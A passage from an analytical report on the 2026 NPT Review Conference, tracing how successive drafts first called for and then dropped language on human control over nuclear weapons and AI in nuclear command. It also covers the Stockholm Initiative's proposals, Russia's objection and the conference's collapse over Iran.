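### Two papers for the 2026 conference

Several Stockholm members also belonged to other groups that filed papers for the review conference. The 12-member Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative includes four of them, Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, as well as Mexico. That group's working paper of 25 March 2026 nevertheless leaves out both AI in nuclear command and human control.

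The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) mentions technology once under risk reduction. It proposes that the conference encourage further work on practical measures, recognising the relevance of 11 subjects, the eighth of which is "minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". The wording closely follows the stronger 2022 draft sentence that Heather Williams quoted, but omits the commitment by the nuclear-weapon states and would have the conference only call the subject relevant.

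| Text | Does it name AI? | What humans should control | Form of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Initiative, April 2025 | Yes | Decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nuclear-weapon states "should commit" |
| Chair's recommendations, May 2025 | Not in the passage on technology | Decisions linked to nuclear use | Nuclear-weapon states should reaffirm a commitment |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | Yes | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | The Assembly "demands" it |
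| Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, March 2026 | No | Not mentioned | The conference would encourage further work |

The age of the material may explain the gap, since the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative says it based its recommendations largely on its earlier working papers, some from previous review cycles. Its members had also just split over the resolution, which Mexico sponsored and Australia supported while Japan abstained, so new wording on AI might have been difficult to agree. The paper covers other nuclear risks more fully than the Stockholm group's 2025 paper, because it addresses entanglement and lower alert levels. It also credits the Stockholm Initiative, among others, with drawing attention to nuclear risk reduction during the review cycle.

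The second paper, "Reducing the Risk of Nuclear Conflict", is dated 4 March 2026. UNODA lists its sponsors only as "Multiple States". According to Reaching Critical Will, 17 governments had submitted a paper with the same title to the 2025 Preparatory Committee. Nine of them belonged to the Stockholm group: Argentina, Canada, Finland, Germany, Japan, Kazakhstan, South Korea, Sweden and Switzerland. France, the United Kingdom and the United States also signed the 2025 paper.

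That partnership had an advantage over the Stockholm Initiative, which has never had a nuclear-weapon state among its sponsors. Three of the governments that would have to carry out any measures had helped to write them. But each of the three could also refuse wording it disliked, and in the autumn all three had refused Mexico's wording. Neither Russia nor China signed the 2025 paper, so even a firm promise on human control from this group would have come only from states that had already made one.

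## The 2026 review conference and the deletion of human control

The eleventh review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, less than three months after New START expired. Within days Norway's delegate, Hans Christian Kjølseth, delivered a joint statement for the 14 governments that had sponsored the group's papers of 2024 and 2025. The Stockholm Initiative's statement is online under the title *NPT*.

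The members used most of the statement to recall what they had already written. They called the stepping stones and the risk reduction package "valid and essential", and listed one paper from 2024 and two from 2025, but none from 2026. They summarized the technology paper as stressing the need to understand emerging technologies better, take "meaningful steps to reduce associated risks" and use the opportunities for disarmament and non-proliferation. They did not mention AI, cyber threats or human control, although human control had been one of that paper's two firmest requests.

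The omission may mean little, because the statement gives each paper only a sentence or two. But the 14 had failed to vote together on Mexico's resolution the previous autumn, so a joint call for human control would have been awkward. Sweden also left the subject out of its national statement. Sweden (2026) pointed to the Stockholm group's papers and to those of a second group on the risk of nuclear conflict, and hoped that both would help the conference "find consensus language". It also said it fully supported NATO's nuclear sharing, the practice of stationing American nuclear weapons in allied countries.

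### The first draft

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a full draft on 6 May, in the second week. Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Clock Ticks Down* that no comparable text appeared in 2022 until the last week. Viet hoped the Main Committees would negotiate over his wording instead of restating national positions. He called the text a zero draft so that nobody would take it for a final offer.

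In paragraph 61, on technology, the conference would call for "the effective maintenance of human control over nuclear weapons at all times", until all such weapons are gone. It would ask the parties to hold "transparent and evidence-based discussions" to build confidence on the issue. It would also ask them to work towards agreed measures against the risks that emerging technologies create for nuclear weapons, including entanglement and "interference in communications and command and control".

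This went well beyond the president's last text of 2022, which had omitted both human control and entanglement. The demand was also broader than the Stockholm group's formal request of 2025, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Control over the weapons would plausibly cover their custody and launch equipment, but would not clearly cover warning software, which is not a weapon.

The quotations from the first three drafts come from comparisons that an anonymous user posted online. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026) compares the zero draft with the revision of 13 May. A second comparison with the same title, *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), covers the revision of 17 May. The comparisons are unofficial, but much of their wording on technology also appears in reports by the UN, the Arms Control Association and the analyst Hassan Elbahtimy.

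### Two revisions, narrower and then vaguer

The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) reports that many states supported the sentence on human control. Several delegations said the draft did not deal adequately with AI in nuclear command, and several asked for stronger language requiring effective human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

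Viet responded to both requests in the first revision (Rev.1) on 13 May. He named AI for the first time by adding "in particular artificial intelligence" to the passage on risks. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* attributes the addition to pressure from several states.

He handled the request about decisions differently, replacing the phrase "over nuclear weapons" rather than adding to it. The new text called for "human control and involvement over decisions to employ nuclear weapons". This narrowed a sentence that delegations had asked to strengthen, leaving it close in scope to the Stockholm group's formal request of 2025.

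The draft kept the word "effective", which critics could have used to object to a system in which a leader only approved what a machine reported. But it did not define the word, so each government would have decided for itself whether its own arrangements were effective.

Under Rev.1, the conference would also have welcomed the nuclear-weapon states' own statements on human control, which all five had made by then. Russia made the most recent one in the national report it submitted before the conference. *Messages from Moscow* (strategicsimplicity, 2026) quotes Russia as saying that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". The report called this "an absolute constant" amid technological progress and noted that Russian doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president. The newsletter's author knew of no earlier Russian statement like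 it and hoped that the conference might now agree on the subject.

The five states made different commitments. France, the United Kingdom and the United States included the actions that inform and carry out a decision to use nuclear weapons, while China accepted human control over only the decision itself. Russia's phrase "in the field of nuclear weapons" is broad, but "involvement and judgment" could describe an officer who reviews a computer's recommendation without being able to overrule it. The conference would have treated the five statements as equivalent by welcoming them together.

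The second revision (Rev.2) followed on the evening of 17 May. Viet strengthened the wording to call for "full and effective" human control "at all times". He kept the reference to AI and the welcome for the five states' statements, and removed the references to entanglement and to interference with command and control. Only the online comparison dates these cuts to Rev.2, but the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) confirms that both subjects were in the first draft and missing from the last.

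The deleted words identified interference with command systems as a risk that states should agree to reduce. They would not have forbidden anything, but they would have given the Stockholm group a basis for seeking the pledge it had proposed in 2025. Rev.2 called for measures against risks in general, so a government that wanted to keep its means of disrupting a rival's command network could more easily have steered the talks toward other risks.

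Viet also changed what the parties would discuss. In the first two drafts, they would have held talks to build confidence about human control. In Rev.2, the talks would aim at measures to reduce technological risks and to "maximize the potential benefits" of technology for disarmament and non-proliferation. Human control remained a demand, but the parties would no longer be instructed to work out what it meant.

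### The third revision drops human control

On 21 May, the day before the conference ended, Viet issued a new text that cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45 and the preamble from 19 paragraphs to seven. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an analysis published the same day, found that all explicit language on human control had been removed, along with the request to reduce the risks of AI. The new text instead listed "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" as one of several topics for risk reduction.

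| Draft | Human control | Emerging technologies | Entanglement and interference with command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | Over nuclear weapons | Agree on measures against risks; AI not named | Both named |
| Rev.1, 13 May | Over decisions to employ nuclear weapons | Agree on measures against risks; AI named | Both named |
| Rev.2, 17 May | As in Rev.1, but "full and effective" | Agree on measures against risks and make the most of benefits; AI named | Neither named |
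| Rev.3, 21 May | Absent | Discuss "risks and benefits" | Neither named |
| Rev.4, 22 May | Absent | Discuss "risks and benefits" | Neither named |

The rest of the list was weaker too. In Rev.2 the conference would have called on the nuclear-weapon states to "agree to measures necessary to prevent nuclear war". In Rev.3 it would have asked them to "explore voluntary measures" and cautioned that no measures suit every case. Elbahtimy notes that Viet also removed references to the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and to agreements to exchange notifications and data. Elbahtimy expected the changes to disappoint Switzerland, a Stockholm Initiative member, and the other middle powers that had pressed for a robust risk-reduction framework.

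Rev.3 was weaker on technology than the unadopted 2022 text, which would have committed the five nuclear-weapon states to dialogue. Under the 2026 text, they would only have explored voluntary measures, with technology as one possible topic. Its one improvement was to use the word "risks" instead of the earlier text's neutral "implications".

Viet needed a shorter document, which partly explains the deletion. Rev.3 also omitted the earlier passages on New START and a paragraph on the safety of nuclear plants in Ukraine. But length alone does not explain the choice, since a call for human control takes up one line and Viet included a much less substantive line on technology.

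He circulated the last draft in the early hours of 22 May. The UN calls it Rev.4, while some analysts cite it as CRP.4. It kept the phrase on risks and benefits. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, writes that the language on AI was removed in this draft, but Elbahtimy's analysis from the previous day shows that it was already gone.

### Supporters and Russia's objection

The call for human control had wide backing at first. Sethi and Samudra name the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of it. Cambodia argued that nobody can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Switzerland and South Korea belong to the Stockholm Initiative, and Indonesia is a former member, but most of the support came from outside the group. The Non-Aligned Movement alone is far larger than the group and includes many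 states that reject nuclear deterrence.

Russia called the reference unnecessary and, according to Rauf, also insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". The objection seems inconsistent with Russia's national report, in which it had just told the parties that it kept people decisively involved.

Russia's earlier statements suggest why it might make the promise alone but resist a joint one. In the autumn of 2025 it told the General Assembly that governments had not agreed on what AI or human control meant, and that the discussion belonged mainly to nuclear-armed states. In its national report it also linked nuclear risk-reduction measures to the international security environment, and said it would not pursue them through the group of five. Russia can interpret its own national statement as it chooses, but if a review conference adopts a sentence, 190 other parties can quote it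 and ask whether Russia is complying.

"Unnecessary" is a weak objection, because if every nuclear-weapon state already keeps people in control, a sentence recording this would require no change from them and would reassure the other parties. Russia's earlier complaint about definitions was stronger, but the parties could have settled the definitions in the discussions that the first two drafts proposed.

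### Whether Russia stood alone

Commentators disagree about the role of the other four nuclear-weapon states. Rauf, who circulated a comparison of the last two drafts to diplomats in Vienna, writes that only Russia opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. Sethi and Samudra also name only Russia as an objector, but attribute the outcome to the nuclear-armed states together. In their view, these states refused even softer wording than Mexico's resolution because they want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a "bargaining chip".

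France, the United Kingdom and the United States had a mixed record on human control. All three had voted against Mexico's resolution, so they clearly would not accept just any wording that other governments proposed. But they had also repeated their own commitment and complained that the resolution neglected the "potential benefits" of AI. Viet made substantial concessions to them. He adopted their phrase "human control and involvement" and welcomed their statements in Rev.1, then added the "potential benefits" of technology in Rev.2. His paragraph also asked for less than the resolution had, since it covered decisions rather than whole command systems and did not ask governments to publish their policies.

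China had even less apparent reason to object. Xi had accepted human control over the decision in 2024, and China was not among the states that voted against the resolution. On 18 May its delegate told the conference that delegations would have to "make deletions from the new text" and set disputes aside, according to a machine-generated transcript from the United Nations (2026). He was speaking generally and had not yet received his instructions from Beijing. His remark shows that China was ready for a shorter document, but not that it wanted this paragraph removed.

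Other evidence suggests that the four were content to see the language on human control removed. On the last day the American delegate said that his government had been "prepared to join" a consensus on Rev.4, which omitted human control. Sethi and Samudra list none of the five among the supporters. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the five worked together to strip the drafts of specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of nuclear weapons, but they do not say the same about AI.

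The public record of the negotiations stops before the decisive point. Main Committee I, which dealt with disarmament, adopted its report on 15 May. Its subsidiary body on disarmament and the prevention of nuclear war had met only twice, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Nobody had volunteered to chair a drafting committee, so Viet opened Rev.2 to the whole conference on 18 May and went through it in order. After two full sessions, delegations had not finished the preamble and so had not reached human control, which was in operative paragraph 59.

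The following day Viet closed the talks to observers and civil society, and the UN stopped broadcasting them. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) reports that some parties had asked for this but does not name them. When the next draft became public two days later, it no longer mentioned human control. Any argument over the wording of Rev.2 therefore took place in private.

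On this evidence, only Russia has been identified as an objector, so the claim that all five refused the language goes beyond the evidence. Russia probably objected, and the others did not think the paragraph worth contesting. The other four are unlikely to have been using the language as a bargaining chip, because they had already promised human control without getting anything in return from the non-nuclear-weapon states. In their votes on the resolution, three of those four had declined to let other governments define that promise.

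Under the consensus rule, one state's objection was enough to remove the paragraph, so the result in New York would have been the same whether Russia objected alone or with others. The distinction matters for what states could try next. The other four nuclear-weapon states could make a joint commitment without Russia if it is the only objector, but if they share its reluctance, they may go no further than their separate national statements.

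### Where the wording came from

The 2026 drafts contain much less evidence of the Stockholm group's influence than the 2022 drafts, some of which repeated 20 or 30 consecutive words of the group's text. None of the three 2026 versions of the technology paragraph shares a long passage with the group's papers. They also omit most of what the group asked for in 2025, including fail-safe reviews, reports on technological risks and a pledge not to attack command systems.

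The zero draft's call for states to maintain human control until they have eliminated nuclear weapons had several likely sources. Mexico's resolution contained the same call, and Harold Agyeman, who chaired the last Preparatory Committee session, had recommended something similar in May 2025. The Non-Aligned Movement, the New Agenda Coalition and Brazil had all raised the subject in working papers for the conference, according to strategicsimplicity. Viet did not need the Stockholm paper to know that many parties wanted such a sentence.

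The later wording draws more on the language of the nuclear-weapon states. The phrase "control and involvement" comes from the paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted in 2022. The Stockholm group referred to that commitment in 2025 but left out the word "control", so it is unlikely to be the source of the full phrase.

The two examples of risk in the zero draft match the group's papers more closely. In Berlin in 2020 the ministers had asked the nuclear-weapon states to reverse the entanglement of their conventional and nuclear systems, and in 2025 the group had asked them to refrain from "interference" with command systems. Few other NPT papers had covered both subjects. But each match is only one shared term, and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative had also written about entanglement in March 2026. The group may have helped to keep these subjects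 under discussion, but the drafts do not show that Viet worked from its text.

The closest parallel is the sentence Viet added to Rev.2 on the benefits of technology "to the disarmament and non-proliferation regime". Three weeks earlier the group had spoken of "harnessing the opportunities for a more effective and efficient non-proliferation and disarmament regime". Both texts place the benefits straight after the reduction of risks and relate them to the treaty system rather than nuclear forces. This is moderate evidence of the group's influence, but it is weakened by the Western governments' complaint about "potential benefits", because Viet used the same words.

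If the group did contribute that sentence, it helped write the part of the paragraph that lasted longest. The word "benefits" remained in Rev.3 and Rev.4, after the president had deleted the references to human control, AI, entanglement and interference. But the shorter version no longer tied the benefits to disarmament and non-proliferation, so a government could have read "risks and benefits" as including the benefits of AI for its own nuclear command.

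### The dispute over Iran

The conference failed for reasons unrelated to AI. The United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and began attacking Iran again in February 2026. On the first day of the conference, the American delegation objected to Iran's nomination as one of many vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post.

Viet had tried to record both sides' grievances in the zero draft. One paragraph expressed concern at the International Atomic Energy Agency board's finding that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The next noted "grave concerns" about attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities. Iran objected to the first and the United States to the second. In Rev.1, Viet replaced the passage on Iranian facilities with a general statement about attacks on peaceful nuclear sites, but still named Iran in the passage on compliance.

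By Rev.3, the text stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The NPT already bars Iran, as a non-nuclear-weapon state, from acquiring them. Iran objected to being singled out while the text did not mention the attacks on its facilities. In the final draft, Viet put the paragraph in brackets, which usually means that delegations have not agreed on a passage. According to Elbahtimy, it was the only paragraph Viet bracketed.

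Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused it and complained that the earlier criticism of the attacks had disappeared. When the conference met again at about 5 p.m. on 22 May, Viet announced that it could not reach agreement and that he would not put Rev.4 forward for adoption. No state therefore had to reject the document in public.

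The American delegate blamed Iran for holding the other parties "hostage" and suggested that the review process might have lost its relevance. Iran's delegate replied that two nuclear-armed states had attacked his country and were using the conference to distort the facts. Viet told journalists that "no one blocked consensus". He said he had seen that there was no consensus and wanted to preserve his neutrality. He called the wording on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure, but said that other sections had caused difficulties too.

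Some of those difficulties came from his attempts to satisfy Russia. Between Rev.3 and Rev.4 he removed a paragraph on North Korea's nuclear programme and a reference to safety principles for the Zaporizhzhya plant, apparently because Russia objected. The cuts upset several European states, Japan and South Korea. The New Agenda Coalition disliked the final draft's emphasis on "strategic risk reduction", which it saw as a way for the nuclear-weapon states to attach new conditions to disarmament. Elbahtimy found widespread indifference to the text even among the treaty's traditional supporters.

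Deleting the language on human control may have removed one reason for Russia to oppose the document, and Russia said at the end that it regretted Viet's decision not to table it. But the states that had wanted the language gave it up without getting an agreement, because the document failed over a different paragraph.

### A lost chance to ask questions

The conference came closer to agreeing on a procedure that could have helped with technological risks. In Rev.3 Viet proposed that each nuclear-weapon state present its national report in a dedicated session. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs would have collected questions from other parties in advance. A government could then have asked Russia what "decisive human involvement" meant, or asked the United States which actions it considered critical to informing a nuclear decision. The Stockholm group had wanted reports on technological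 risks since 2021, and this procedure would have let other states follow up on them.

Viet weakened the proposal in the final draft by limiting it to the next review cycle, dropping the requirement for interactive discussion and moving the sessions into a "private plenary". Elbahtimy thought "private" probably meant excluding civil society and international organisations. Governments could still have raised human control in these sessions.

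After Viet announced the failure, the United States tried to save the section on the review process by turning it into a separate decision. Japan, a Stockholm Initiative member, supported the idea. Russia and China opposed it, and China argued that delegations could not pick out one part of a package. Viet found no consensus on the proposal, so the section was not adopted either.

### After the conference

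The United Nations summarised closing remarks by two members of the Stockholm group, Japan and South Korea. Japan spoke about education on the effects of nuclear weapons, and South Korea regretted that the conference could not send even a simple message on North Korea. Neither summary mentions human control, which South Korea had supported earlier in the conference. Canada, another member, urged the nuclear-weapon states to "honour their word" on disarmament, in reply to the American argument that the NPT is not a disarmament treaty.

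On 2 June, Viet told the Arms Control Association's annual meeting that the failure was "not surprising" (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, 2026, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*). He had spent months trying to prevent it and had warned that the treaty could lose its credibility if another conference failed.

The parties did agree on a timetable for the next cycle. The Preparatory Committee will meet in Vienna in 2028, Geneva in 2029 and New York in 2030, before a review conference in New York in 2031. The Netherlands had proposed a shorter schedule, with two preparatory sessions and a conference in 2030. Argentina and Canada, also members of the Stockholm group, joined the proposal, as did Australia and several EU states. Rauf objected that fewer sessions would leave less time to hold the nuclear-weapon states to their promises, and the proposal did not win enough support. The Stockholm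 Initiative will have to wait about two years before it can raise human control at another Preparatory Committee.
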